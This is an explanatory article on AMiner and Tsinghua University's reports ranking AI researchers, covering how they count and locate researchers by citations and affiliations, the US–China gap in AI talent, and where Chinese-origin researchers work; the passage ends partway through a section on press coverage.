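# AMiner's AI talent reports on Chinese and global AI researchers

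## What are AMiner's AI talent reports, and who produced them?

AMiner is a free online platform for searching and analysing academic papers. The computer scientist Tang Jie and his team at Tsinghua University in Beijing launched it in 2006. Its database links papers to their authors, authors to their employers, and each paper to later work that cites it. Since 2018, AMiner and several Tsinghua institutes have used that database to produce reports and rankings of artificial intelligence researchers. These cover where the researchers work, how often their peers cite them and, in some cases, which countries they have moved between.

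The publications have similar titles but differ in method. Some rank the hundred most cited people in a subfield, while others map a thousand people found through a keyword search. The most famous number in this area, a 2018 estimate that China had 18,232 AI researchers, comes from a different part of Tsinghua, and it is unclear whether AMiner had any role in it.

### The platform

AMiner began with its founders' research on academic social networks, meaning who works with whom and who influences whom. Tang and five co-authors described the system, then called ArnetMiner, at the KDD data-mining conference in 2008, and a later AMiner slide deck still gives that paper as the reference for the platform. China's National High-tech R&D Program and the National Science Foundation of China funded the work, according to *Daniel Gatica-Perez among 2018th most influential scholars by AMiner*, a notice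 from the Swiss research institute Idiap about one of its own staff. The AMiner services that Idiap lists are mostly practical, such as finding an expert, recommending a reviewer or evaluating academic performance. Counting a country's AI talent is a further use of the same records.

According to Idiap, the database covered more than 136 million researchers, 230 million papers and 368,402 venues (journals and conferences) in 2018. By early 2020 the paper count had passed 270 million. The researcher count is far larger than the number of working scientists in the world, partly because the papers go back to the nineteenth century and presumably also because some people have more than one record.

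Zhipu AI became involved in 2020. The Beijing company grew out of the same Tsinghua research community and is now better known for its GLM language models. The cover of Tsinghua University's *AI 2000 人工智能全球 2000 位最具影响力学者* (2020), a ranking of the world's most influential AI scholars, credits AMiner with the data and Zhipu only with "technical support". The publishers it lists are two Tsinghua bodies, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a knowledge-intelligence research centre that the university runs jointly with the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

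### How a paper becomes a person in a country

No register lists the world's AI researchers, so AMiner starts from papers and works backwards.

AMiner first chooses which papers to include. For AI 2000, it used 140,377 papers by 291,634 authors, published in 44 journals and conferences over about ten years. For a 2018 report on supercomputing, it instead searched for the keyword "supercomputer". Both methods miss researchers whose employers keep results private and those who publish in places AMiner didn't cover.

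Telling the authors apart is harder. Many people share names like Wei Chen or Yu Wang, both of which appear in the top ten of an AI 2000 subfield, and the problem is worse when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Software has to use clues such as co-authors, topics and employers to decide whether two papers by "Wei Chen" have the same author. Merging two people creates one scholar with too many citations, while splitting one person in two divides their citations and may keep them off the list. The method section of Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020* (2020), an AI development report for the decade 2011–2020, mentions this step, known as name disambiguation, but gives no error rate for it. Name order is also inconsistent in AI 2000, which lists the speech researcher Li Deng as "Deng Li" but otherwise puts given names first.

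AMiner next takes each researcher's employer, or affiliation, from papers. It also extracts whole profiles from the web, and had extracted more than a million by the time of its slide deck. The deck's worked example is Ruud Bolle of IBM. The software fills in his position, address, email and education, which includes a 1984 doctorate from Brown University and earlier study at Delft in the Netherlands. Analysts can later use the education fields to see where a researcher came from as well as where that researcher works.

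Finally, a researcher's country is the one where their employer is located. Bolle's IBM address is in New York State, so he would count for the United States whatever his nationality. AI 2000 uses the *current* employer. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun wrote their paper on residual networks, one of the most cited in computer vision, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, but AI 2000 counts He for the United States and the other three for China. Conversely, Yangqing Jia, who led work on the Caffe deep-learning software at Berkeley, counts for China. A country's total in this ranking therefore reflects where influential people worked when AMiner compiled it, which can differ from where they did their influential work.

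### Terms that recur

The *h-index* is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. The index rises with a steady output of cited work, and a single very highly cited paper barely changes it.

AMiner often reports the h-index, but AI 2000 ranks researchers by citations to their papers in selected venues, so one highly cited paper can determine a researcher's rank. In the database subfield, seven people with h-indices from 4 to 23 tie for second place. All seven co-wrote a 2010 Google paper on Pregel, a system for processing very large graphs. In machine learning, Alex Krizhevsky, with an h-index of 13, ranks fourth, two places below Geoffrey Hinton, whose h-index is 165.

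An *entry* is one scholar's place on one AI 2000 subfield list. Yoshua Bengio is on four lists (machine learning, classic AI, speech recognition and natural language processing), so he accounts for four entries. In 2020 there were 2,000 entries and, after duplicates were removed, 1,833 people. The overlaps given in the report (two scholars on four lists, 20 on three and 127 on two) would leave 1,827 people, a trivial difference. Confusing entries with people matters more. Tsinghua University wrote that 473 people, or 23.7 percent, had an h-index above 60. That percentage is correct only if the denominator is the 2,000 entries, so the 473 probably includes some people more than once.

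The figure of 18,232 researchers in China at the end of 2017 is a *stock*, the number of people in a place on one date. A "talent migration" chart shows *flows*, the number of people who moved in or out over a period. A country can have a large stock while losing people every year, so neither measure can replace the other.

### The reports from 2018 to 2021

In 2018 AMiner issued reports on single fields, including natural language processing and supercomputing. The supercomputing report, *超级计算机研究报告*, has the typical contents. It takes the top 1,000 scholars for the keyword, maps them worldwide and within China, charts their migration between countries, and breaks them down by h-index and sex (97 percent were men). The text beside the migration chart says that China gained more people than it lost, but gives no numbers or time period.

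The label "Top 1,000" may also mislead, because two thirds of these scholars had an h-index of 10 or less, which is modest for a global elite. Either the keyword search found far fewer than a thousand prominent specialists, or many of the profiles were incomplete. AMiner stated in the small print that the results come from automatic analysis and are for reference only, and that the team does not guarantee their accuracy or completeness.

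AMiner also released its Most Influential Scholar list that year, with a quite different design. Its software ranked people within each AI subfield by citations to papers in leading venues between 2007 and 2017. Daniel Gatica-Perez of Idiap, for example, was listed for both multimedia and web and knowledge engineering. The list is recognisably the forerunner of AI 2000, which also uses a ten-year window and automatic selection.

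The reports then became broader. Slides for Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2019* (2019) present an AI development report organised by subfield, covering the concepts, history, key papers and people of each. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi were the chief editors. The cover lists the joint centre with the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the body that runs award selection for the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Talent was one of the report's two selling points, with a promise to catch the whole network of talent "in one net". The slides include maps of data-mining experts, a page on "talent loss" and a sample table of Chinese scholars' collaborations abroad, in which 541 papers had American partners and 116 had partners from Singapore, the next highest country.

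AI 2000 followed in early 2020, with a talent exchange centre under Beijing's science and technology commission as strategic partner. The editors chose 20 subfields. In each, the ten most cited scholars of the past decade win an award and the next ninety get a nomination. Citation counts come from Google Scholar, with a cut-off of 31 December 2019. The "2000" in the name could refer to the 2,000 awards given over ten years (ten a year in each of 20 subfields) or the 2,000 entries in a single year (a hundred in each subfield). People who quote a country total from the ranking almost always mean the second. Tang Jie, the platform's founder, came ninth in data mining. This need not mean anything improper, since the ranking uses a citation formula.

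The label "AI" is broad here, covering 20 subfields that include databases, computer networks, chip technology and the theory of computation. In the 2020 development report, Tsinghua University classed seven of the 20 as core AI technologies, such as machine learning and computer vision, and the other thirteen as "extended" ones. So by the publishers' own classification, 65 percent of the entries in AI 2000 are in fields outside the core.

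That 2020 report came from the same two Tsinghua bodies as the ranking, and it contains a chapter on "high-level" AI talent. It defines a high-level scholar as someone on AI 2000, and its key findings repeat the ranking's figure for the American share, 62.2 percent, so the report doesn't independently confirm that figure. It adds other material, such as the distribution of these scholars among Chinese cities (over 40 percent were in Beijing) and separate country rankings by number of papers.

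AMiner's *Smart Talent Development Report* of January 2021 charts China's research workforce as a whole, along with research spending, from 2015 to 2019. For at least one task in talent management, it also compares "traditional" practice and its shortcomings with a "smart" solution. One appendix lists high-level AI journals and conferences. Another describes the functions and services of AMiner's own talent system, so the report is partly a product presentation.

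Under its rules, AI 2000 is to publish a new list every year from 2020 to 2029. The 2020 edition's citation data stop at the end of 2019, before the boom in large language models, so its country totals don't show the state of AI research in late 2026.

### Who wrote the China AI Development Report 2018?

The China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, a policy research centre at Tsinghua, wrote the *China AI Development Report 2018*. Tsinghua University (2018) announced its launch on 13 July 2018, where the contents were presented by Xue Lan, director of the institute and dean of the university's School of Public Policy and Management. Schwarzman College's notice for the English edition, *中国人工智能发展报告2018发布暨高端国际对话会* (2018), and China IP News' *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*, an article on the website of China's patent office, both call it the institute's report. A bookmark record,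 TagTeam's *China's AI Development Report 2018* (2019), shows that the English PDF was hosted on the public policy school's site.

It is not established whether AMiner contributed to the report's talent data. None of these accounts names a supplier or mentions AMiner. Synced's *New Report Says Chinese AI is Rich in Funding* and Deng's *China's AI industry gets the most funding* credit only Tsinghua. Xue Lan told the launch audience that the report used "first-hand data with high reliability", which would fit a Tsinghua database but also many other sources.

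Policy scholars produced the 2018 report, and computer scientists produced the 2019 and 2020 development reports. They are easy to confuse because they all come from Tsinghua, include figures on researchers' h-indices, and have Chinese titles that differ by little more than the word for "China". The figure of 18,232 should be attributed to the policy institute unless the 2018 report's data notes list AMiner as the source.

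## How do the reports count AI researchers, and how large is the gap between China and the US?

The United States has more AI researchers than China in all of these reports, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. In a broad count of people doing AI research, the US has about one and a half times as many as China. Among people who publish in leading conferences and journals, it has nearly three times as many. On AI 2000's lists of highly cited scholars, it has had roughly five to six times as many entries.

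### The 2018 estimate

The broadest count comes from the *China AI Development Report 2018*. Deng (2018), in *China's AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US*, reported that the 18,232 researchers in China made up 8.9 percent of the world total, compared with 13.9 percent for the US. Those shares imply about 205,000 researchers worldwide and 28,500 in the US, which is 1.56 times the Chinese number. Synced gave the US share as 13.2 percent, which is probably an error, since Axios (2018) gave nearly 14 percent and China Daily's *China's AI industry gains momentum* (2018) also gave 13.9 percent.

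China Daily called the people counted "AI technology research talents", which suggests researchers and not everyone with a job in AI. None of the four news accounts gives the criteria for being counted, or the h-index required for the report's top tier. Deng reports only that China had one-fifth as many people in that tier as the US, and Synced only that China had fewer than 1,000, so the US had at most about 5,000. Since the US had just 1.56 times as many researchers overall, a researcher in the US was about three times as likely to be in the top tier as one in China.

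According to China Daily, the same report ranked China first in the world for highly cited papers, which seems odd given how small China's top tier is. The h-index may explain much of this. A high index requires a long publication record, so a country with many newcomers can produce plenty of highly cited papers and still have few researchers with a high index. Tsinghua University's *Report of Smart Talent Development* (2021) provides some support for this explanation. It puts the share of AI professionals with ten years' experience at 71.5 percent in the US and 38.7 percent in China.

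### Authors in leading venues

That January 2021 report also has its own count, which is more clearly defined. It covers people who published papers in a fixed list of leading AI journals and conferences, and assigns them to countries by employer. Tsinghua University put the worldwide total at 155,408 scholars in more than 120 countries. The US had 49,116 and China 17,368, a ratio of 2.83 to 1.

The US also had 69,764 papers to China's 25,418, or 2.74 to 1. The number of papers per author is almost the same in the two countries (1.42 and 1.46), so the American lead in papers comes from having more authors.

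The count for China includes institutions outside the mainland. Of the ten Chinese institutions with the most papers, two are in Hong Kong and one is in Taiwan. Microsoft, which had 1,900 authors, is listed as an American institution but also has a large laboratory in Beijing. This hardly affects the national ratio, which would be 2.7 to 1 even if AMiner had assigned all 1,900 authors to the US and a third of them worked in China.

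### AI 2000

AI 2000 covers far fewer people, only the hundred most cited in each subfield. The editors choose one to six venues per subfield. They start from the top-rated conferences and journals in the China Computer Federation's catalogue and a similar classification by the Association for Computing Machinery, then ask specialists about newer fields.

Most papers have several authors, so the ranking also depends on how AMiner divides the citations among them. Tsinghua University's *Report of AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award* (2021) gives the formula. On a paper with *n* authors, the author in position *k* has this share of the citations:

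$$p_k = \frac{w_k}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n-1} + \frac{1}{2}}$$

Here $w_k$ is $1/k$ for every author except the last, whose $w_n$ is $1/2$. A sole author gets all the citations. On the four-author paper on residual networks, Kaiming He gets 43 percent of the citations, Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun get 21 percent each, and Shaoqing Ren gets 14 percent.

The 2020 edition seems to have given every co-author full credit. Seven people tied for second place in multimedia that year, including Yangqing Jia, the lead author of the Caffe paper. In 2021 they were no longer tied, and Jia ranked first.

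For 2022, Tsinghua University's *Analysis Report Of The World's Most Influential AI Scholar (AI 2000)* (2022) has 1,146 entries for the US (57.3 percent) and 232 for China (11.6 percent), a ratio of 4.9 to 1. Britain came third with 115. The national totals hide large differences between subfields:

| Subfield, 2022 | US entries | Chinese entries |
|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | 31 | 36 |
| Internet of things | 26 | 29 |
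| Classic AI | 42 | 32 |
| Computer vision | 65 | 14 |
| Natural language processing | 77 | 6 |
| Machine learning | 59 | 5 |
| Human-computer interaction | 60 | 1 |
| Theory of computation | 66 | 1 |

The US led in 18 of the 20 subfields, and China had fewer than ten entries in 11 of them. In machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, the subfields closest to today's large AI models, the US had 201 entries and China had 25. Multimedia, the internet of things and classic AI supply 97 of China's 232 entries. In the 2021 edition, multimedia and classic AI covered only one conference each, and the internet of things only two journals, so a different choice of venues could change China's total noticeably.

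### Errors and unstable figures

Two of the reports give different US shares for the 2020 edition of AI 2000. Tsinghua University's *AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award* (2020) gives 62.2 percent, or 1,244 of 2,000 entries. The university's later *Report of Smart Talent Development* gives 67.87 percent because it wrongly divides the same 1,244 entries by the 1,833 distinct people. The same mistake raises China's share from 9.8 to 10.7 percent, so the later report wrongly describes both countries as above 10 percent. The ratio of US to Chinese entries is 6.3 to 1 either way.

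In the 2022 edition, Tsinghua University also wrongly reported that the American total had grown by about 1 percent a year since 2020. It had fallen by 8 percent over the two years, from 1,244 entries in the original 2020 report, while China's total had risen by 18 percent. The university started its calculation from 1,123 American entries in 2020. The conclusion of the 2020 report gives a similar figure of 1,125 American scholars, apparently a count of distinct people, so the editors probably compared people in 2020 with entries in the later years. For China, they used the correct 2020 figure of 196 entries. In the 2021 edition, Tsinghua University had already reported a 6.5 percent American fall in the first year. The ratio of American to Chinese entries fell from 6.3 in 2020 to 5.2 in 2021 and 4.9 in 2022.

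Even the corrected trend is unreliable, because the lists change too much from year to year. Successive ten-year windows share about nine years of papers, so most scholars' citation totals should change slowly. Yet Google's entries fell from 185 to 135, then rose to 181, and Tsinghua's rose from 27 to 39, then fell to 20. Ten of Tsinghua's 20 entries in 2022 were new, so at least 29 of the previous year's 39 had dropped off the list. Job moves could hardly explain that. Changes in the venues, the credit formula or AMiner's employer records are more likely causes.

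The pool of candidates is also unstable. The 2020 edition's figure of 291,634 "authors" is exactly the sum of the 20 subfield totals, so someone who published in three subfields counts three times. The 2021 total, calculated the same way, was only 204,483, although that edition had more venues and more papers. Natural language processing had the same three conferences in both editions, but its author count fell from 16,221 to 8,044.

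Half the authors in a growing field are very unlikely to have disappeared. AMiner may have merged duplicate records or changed how it distinguishes people with the same name. Either change would directly affect headcount comparisons like the 2.83 to 1 ratio for venue authors, and mistakenly merging different people's records would probably shrink the Chinese total more than the American one.

Some of the country labels are wrong or debatable:

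- In the 2021 edition's appendix, Chengxiang Zhai of the University of Illinois appears under Qatar and Jure Leskovec of Stanford under Japan. Someone apparently left most of the previous year's country column in place beside new names. The main text has Zhai in the US, so the error may not have reached the totals.
- The 2022 edition labels DeepMind, a London company, as American. If its 32 entries also went into the American total, moving them to Britain would cut the US to 1,114 and the ratio to 4.8.
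- Hong Kong supplied 36 of China's 196 entries in 2020. Without them, the American lead that year would be 7.8 to 1.

### Why the gap widens towards the top

| Who counts | Date | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2018 report | End of 2017 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Authors in leading AI venues | January 2021 report | 2.8 to 1 |
| Top tier by h-index, 2018 report | End of 2017 | 5 to 1 |
| AI 2000 entries | 2022 edition | 4.9 to 1 |
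| AI 2000 entries | 2020 edition | 6.3 to 1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the counts differ in date and method as well as in selectivity. But the gap also widens within the 2018 report, from 1.6 to 5, and within AMiner's data from around 2020, from 2.8 to 6.3, so the pattern is not just a result of comparing different publishers.

The US had more researchers than China, and a larger share of them made the AI 2000 list, so the gap in top researchers was wider than the gap in total researchers. In AMiner's data, the 1,125 American scholars on AI 2000 equal 2.3 percent of the country's venue authors, while China's 173 equal 1.0 percent.

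Part of the difference in those shares comes from timing, because citations take years to accumulate and a ten-year window favours people who were already publishing when it opened. By the 2021 edition, Tsinghua University found that China had passed the US in AI paper output, but the US still had more than five times as many AI 2000 entries as China. Researchers who joined the field during China's recent expansion had had little time to collect citations. AI 2000 is therefore a poor guide to who is doing the most important work now, and it probably understates China's current position.

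Timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because China had 5 entries in machine learning and 36 in multimedia over the same ten years. Some of the gap must come from what Chinese researchers worked on and where they published.

### People who do not publish

Counts based on papers leave out engineers who build AI systems but publish nothing. Tencent Research Institute and the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin tried to include them in a white paper, *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017). They estimated the global AI talent pool at about 300,000 people, with 200,000 in industry and 100,000 in 367 universities. The university figure includes more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students but only some 6,000 established scholars, so most of those counted are still in training.

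According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, the white paper compared the 300,000 with a demand in the millions and estimated that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research.

Tencent Research Institute and BOSS Zhipin broke down the industry figure by country only for start-ups. In mid-2017, 1,078 American AI start-ups had about 78,700 employees and 592 Chinese ones had about 39,200. The American lead was about 2 to 1 overall, 1.3 to 1 among firms applying AI to products (31,400 to 24,300), and 14 to 1 in chips and processors (17,900 to 1,300).

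These appear to be whole-company headcounts, so they would include sales staff and accountants. According to the white paper, the company databases were not a census, and the team filled missing values with averages of neighbouring entries. The 300,000 figure is therefore a rough estimate, though it does show that paper-based counts miss many people.

Tsinghua University's *Report of Smart Talent Development* counted 464,449 AI patent applications from China between 2010 and 2020 and 148,653 from the US, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. The number of applications doesn't show how many people work in AI, and it is a poor measure of the applications' quality. Still, China's engineering workforce may be larger relative to the American one than the author counts suggest.

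### The position in 2025

The 2022 edition of AI 2000 predates ChatGPT, and a later study found a much smaller gap in overall numbers. Dongbi Data, a Chinese research-analytics company, and an investment and technology office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization studied 96,961 AI papers from 2015 to 2024. According to TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025), the US had more than 63,000 AI researchers and China had 52,000 (53,000 elsewhere in the article), a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.

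Dongbi counted fewer than 10,000 AI researchers in China in 2015. It is unclear whether its figure for each year covers only the people active that year or everyone who had published since the start of the period. A cumulative count can only rise, which would make the growth look steeper than it was. The comparison between the two countries at the end of the period doesn't have this problem.

The US had slightly more papers than China (35,117 to 31,694), but its papers were cited about twice as often, averaging about 65 citations each compared with about 30 for Chinese papers.

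Sources disagree about the US share of top AI researchers. The White House's *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, concluded that the US still produced a larger share of them than China, although China was producing more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates and increasing their number faster. TMTPost reported that only 20 of the researchers on Dongbi's list of the world's top 100 AI researchers worked in the US. The American share of the AI 2000 list was 57 percent in 2022.

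Much of that drop probably comes from the difference in method, since three years of Chinese progress could hardly produce one so large. Dongbi used a proprietary scoring system, and its list has 100 places, compared with 2,000 in AI 2000. The ratio of 1.2 to 1 for all researchers is easier to interpret than the top-100 list because it doesn't depend on how Dongbi scored individuals.

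## What do the reports show about Chinese-origin researchers abroad?

AMiner's early reports charted researchers' moves between countries. Its 2022 analysis of AI 2000 found that about half of the ethnically Chinese scholars were working in the United States and just over a third in China. Other studies found a similar split among machine-learning researchers in 2019, but by 2022 most newly published machine-learning researchers with Chinese first degrees were probably working in China.

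### The migration charts

In the migration chart of AMiner's *Supercomputer Research Report*, the United States had the most people moving in and out. China and Britain gained more people than they lost, while Germany and Canada had a slight net loss. Without counts of inflow or outflow, the size of China's gain is unclear.

The "talent loss" page in Tsinghua University's 2019 slides has a chart but no commentary. Migration seems to have become a less prominent topic after that. The abridged edition of AMiner's *Artificial Intelligence Report of Machine Learning* (2020) maps 2,000 leading scholars by current employer and has no migration chart.

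To draw such a chart, AMiner infers each researcher's career moves from their papers. *CareerMap* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. For each paper, the software records the author's name, affiliation, year of publication, and the affiliation's longitude and latitude. If someone's papers carry a Beijing address until 2011 and a Boston address from 2012, the software infers a move from China to the US in 2012. The real move probably happened earlier, since papers take time to appear. If someone moves to a company and stops publishing, the software misses the move.

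Researchers have traced scientists through their publications since about 2003, according to *The many faces of mobility* (2018). AMiner's raw records were missing many of the affiliations needed to do this. In *Where Have You Been?*, Wu, Tang and Zhang (2018) found that 35.9 percent of a sample of about 1.5 million authors in the database had no affiliation on any paper, and only 11.8 percent had the two or more needed to show a move. In ORCID, a registry where researchers enter their own details, 59.7 percent of a sample had more than one affiliation.

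The software guesses missing affiliations by looking for a co-author with a known employer who probably worked in the same place. This is a reasonable starting point because about 71 percent of papers have at least two authors from one institution. It also uses the author's affiliations in nearby years. Wu, Tang and Zhang tested the guesses against 722 CVs found online. The guesses matched the CVs 67 percent of the time when the software had none of the author's affiliations, and 72 percent when it had some.

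That is a high error rate for tracking moves, because one wrong year in the middle of a career can create two moves that never happened, one out and one back. National charts should be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest, since confusing two universities in the same country doesn't affect them. Shared names cause further errors. Wu and colleagues report that AMiner's method for telling authors apart scored 88.8 percent on a measure that penalises both wrongly merged and wrongly split records. The supercomputing report doesn't explain its method, but it came from the same platform in the same year and probably relied on these techniques.

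Wu and colleagues also mapped the moves of the most influential machine-learning scholars of 2016. More than half were within the US, which also received many scholars from Canada and Britain. Among the 10,000 scholars with the highest h-indices in the whole database, arrivals in Boston and Baltimore declined after 2005, while arrivals in Beijing rose.

A rise in arrivals in Beijing could mean that Chinese scientists were returning from abroad, that foreigners were moving there, or that people were moving from other Chinese cities. Affiliations alone can't distinguish the first two, so *Differentiating Emigration from Return Migration of Scholars Using Name-Based Nationality Detection Models* infers scholars' nationality from their names.

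A net figure can also hide large movements in both directions. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues used data on 5 million AI papers to study migration between China and the US in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. According to a Chinese abstract of the study on the research site Zhuanzhi, most AI scientists who moved to China came from the US, and most who moved to the US came from China.

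### The 2022 count

The 2022 analysis of AI 2000 gives figures for where researchers worked at one point in time, but doesn't track their movement between countries. Tsinghua University counted 628 entries for *huaren* (people of Chinese ethnicity, whatever their nationality), or 31 percent of the 2,000 entries. Of these 628, 49 percent worked in the US, 37 percent in China, 3 percent each in Singapore and Britain, 2 percent in Canada and 6 percent elsewhere.

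About 308 of the ethnically Chinese entries are from the United States, or 27 percent of the US total. About 232 are from China, which equals China's total, so practically every entry from China was counted as ethnically Chinese. That may be accurate, since few foreign computer scientists work there, or the editors may have included everyone employed in the country.

Tsinghua University wrote that the US had "12%" more of these scholars than China, but the gap is 12 percentage points. The US had 308 entries and China had 232, so the US had about a third more.

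The analysis also includes totals for earlier years: 550 entries in 2020 and 553 in 2021. It doesn't divide these by country, but a rough division is possible if all of China's entries were ethnically Chinese in those years too:

| Edition | Ethnically Chinese entries | In China | Abroad | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 550 | 196 | 354 | 36% |
| 2021 | 553 | 222 | 331 | 40% |
| 2022 | 628 | 232 | 396 | 37% |

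These figures show no clear trend towards leaving China or returning to it. The jump of 65 entries abroad in 2022 doesn't mean that 65 people emigrated, because a scholar who has lived in California for twenty years becomes a new entry when enough people cite their papers. The data show where people worked but not where they came from, so they don't justify the conclusion that the US had "absorbed" half of the top ethnically Chinese talent. *The Talent*, by the Paulson Institute's China think tank MacroPolo, makes a similar criticism that most attempts to map AI talent capture only a single moment.

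### Who counts as Chinese?

Tsinghua University didn't explain how it decided who was ethnically Chinese, but software probably inferred it from names. A related report on the main AI conferences of 2020 gives the ethnically Chinese share of authors as 26.05 percent on average and 53.2 percent at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Tsinghua is unlikely to have looked up thousands of authors one by one to produce these figures. Slides by AMiner's founder, Tang, in *AMiner (ArnetMiner)* also list "gender, language, location" among the details the platform holds on experts, and a language label could come from a name. This evidence doesn't confirm the method used for AI 2000.

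Classifying researchers by name would include people from Taiwan and Singapore, as well as the American-born children of immigrants. It would probably include Andrew Ng, who was born in London. It would miss some people with uncommon spellings or married names, and might wrongly include some Koreans and Vietnamese.

Many of the people counted this way never lived in China, so the country of a person's first degree is a better measure of whether China is losing researchers it has trained. That measure also has errors. For example, Tsinghua University described Fei-Fei Li as being of Chinese descent in the 2020 AI 2000 report. She was born in Beijing, moved to the US as a teenager and took her first degree at Princeton, so a study based on first degrees would class her as American.

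### The NeurIPS studies

MacroPolo used education to infer where researchers came from in a series of studies of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), covered the 2018 conference. MacroPolo randomly sampled 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and looked up where each had attended high school or, if it couldn't find that, earned a first degree. It estimated that about a quarter of the conference's 3,824 authors were Chinese-born, of whom 59 percent worked at American institutions and 33 percent at Chinese ones.

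Those two percentages are based on only about 60 people, so each has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The estimate that 78 percent stayed after graduate school in the US is even less reliable because it is based on only 14 people, 11 of whom stayed.

MacroPolo also checked all 113 authors whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation, a much more selective group. Ten were born in China, and all ten worked at or were about to join American institutions.

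Two months later, MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) extended the work to ten years of the conference. Of 15,616 authors, an estimated 2,788 had earned their first degree in China. About 2,054 of them were working abroad, including 1,712 in the US, though the US figure could be off by 23 percent either way. The number of China-educated authors grew from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later.

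MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) introduced its Global AI Talent Tracker, which covered the 2019 conference. Among authors with a first degree from China, 56 percent were in the US and 34 percent in China. Of those who had finished graduate school in the US, 88 percent stayed to work there and 10 percent returned to China.

| Group | Origin judged by | In the US | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
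| AI 2000 entries, 2022 edition | Ethnicity | 49% | 37% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2018 | High school or first degree | 59% | 33% |
| NeurIPS authors over ten years | First degree | 61% | 26% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2019 | First degree | 56% | 34% |

All four groups had more people in the US than in China. The US share is lowest in AMiner's data, even though AMiner counts by ethnicity and so includes Chinese Americans who have never lived in China. The choice of fields probably explains much of the difference, since NeurIPS concentrates on machine learning, one of China's weaker subfields in AI 2000. Counting by ethnicity also includes people from places like Singapore, which may be why 14 percent of AMiner's group worked outside both countries, compared with 10 percent of the 2019 NeurIPS authors.

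AMiner's and MacroPolo's figures also give similar estimates of how much the American lead depends on these researchers. MacroPolo calculated that if everyone of Chinese origin left the US and returned to China, the American lead over China in top-tier researchers would shrink by two thirds. The same exercise with the 2022 AI 2000 figures moves 308 entries from the US to China, which also cuts the lead by two thirds, from 914 entries to 298. Some of the people behind those entries were probably born in the US, so this is only a measure of dependence and not a realistic forecast.

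### Have they stayed?

None of these studies followed the same people over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tracked researchers from the 2020 MacroPolo study, which Matt Sheehan had co-written. That study's sample of 675 authors at the 2019 conference included 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

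The flow to China is small, at fewer than two departures a year from a group of 100. More departures might have been expected, because the US had restricted student visas and prosecuted a number of Chinese researchers, in cases that often collapsed, and China's AI companies had become much more attractive places to work. Studies across many disciplines had also found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese-origin researchers leaving the US.

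Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. The ten who went to China were important despite their small number. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

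The follow-up covers only people who were already in the US in 2019, so it can't show whether younger researchers are still coming. Other evidence suggests they are becoming less likely to. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published in 2024, repeated the original study with authors from the 2022 conference. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half in three years. Chinese institutions' share of all authors grew from 11 to 28 percent, while American institutions' share fell from 59 to 42 percent.

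MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) also reported that Chinese researchers were increasingly staying in China. It put their share of the world's top AI experts at over a quarter, a figure that probably covers a more select group than all the conference's authors.

The 2022 study doesn't give the share of China-educated authors who were working in China, but its other figures allow an estimate. Chinese institutions employed 28 percent of all authors, and nearly half of all authors had studied in China. If nearly everyone at Chinese institutions had studied in China, those institutions employed close to 60 percent of China-educated authors. The same calculation for 2019 gives 38 percent, close to the 37 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang report from the actual data, so the method seems sound. On this estimate, China went from employing a minority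 of these researchers to a clear majority in three years.

MacroPolo has since closed and said it would publish no new work on its site, so any figures there from a supposed later edition of the tracker are worth checking against the originals.

AMiner's 2022 findings probably still hold for established scholars, since so few of those in the US have left. They don't represent people who entered the field more recently well, because a ten-year citation ranking is slow to include them.

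## How have Chinese officials and the media used the reports?

Chinese state media highlighted China's second place in Tsinghua's 2018 figures, while the South China Morning Post and Axios focused more on the country's shortage of top researchers. Official use is harder to trace. In a 2024 briefing based on AMiner data, a government research centre in Shanghai recommended tracking leading scholars for recruitment, but it is unclear whether the city acted on the advice.

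### The 2018 figures in the press

Four days after Tsinghua launched the *China AI Development Report 2018*, the state news agency Xinhua issued a short article, which China Daily published. Xinhua described China's 18,232 AI researchers as "second only to the United States" but left out the much wider gap in the top tier, where China had one-fifth as many people as the United States. The article ended with the report's advice that China should strengthen basic research and nurture top AI talent. A later version of the story, China Daily's *China's AI industry set to post 75% growth* (2018), appeared on 15 August and mentioned the second-place ranking, but not the top-tier gap or the advice.

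Deng used the same percentages in the South China Morning Post to place China "well behind" the US, and described the one-fifth gap as a shortage of high-level talent. Axios told American readers that the US had a serious edge in talent but that China's funding threatened the US lead in AI.

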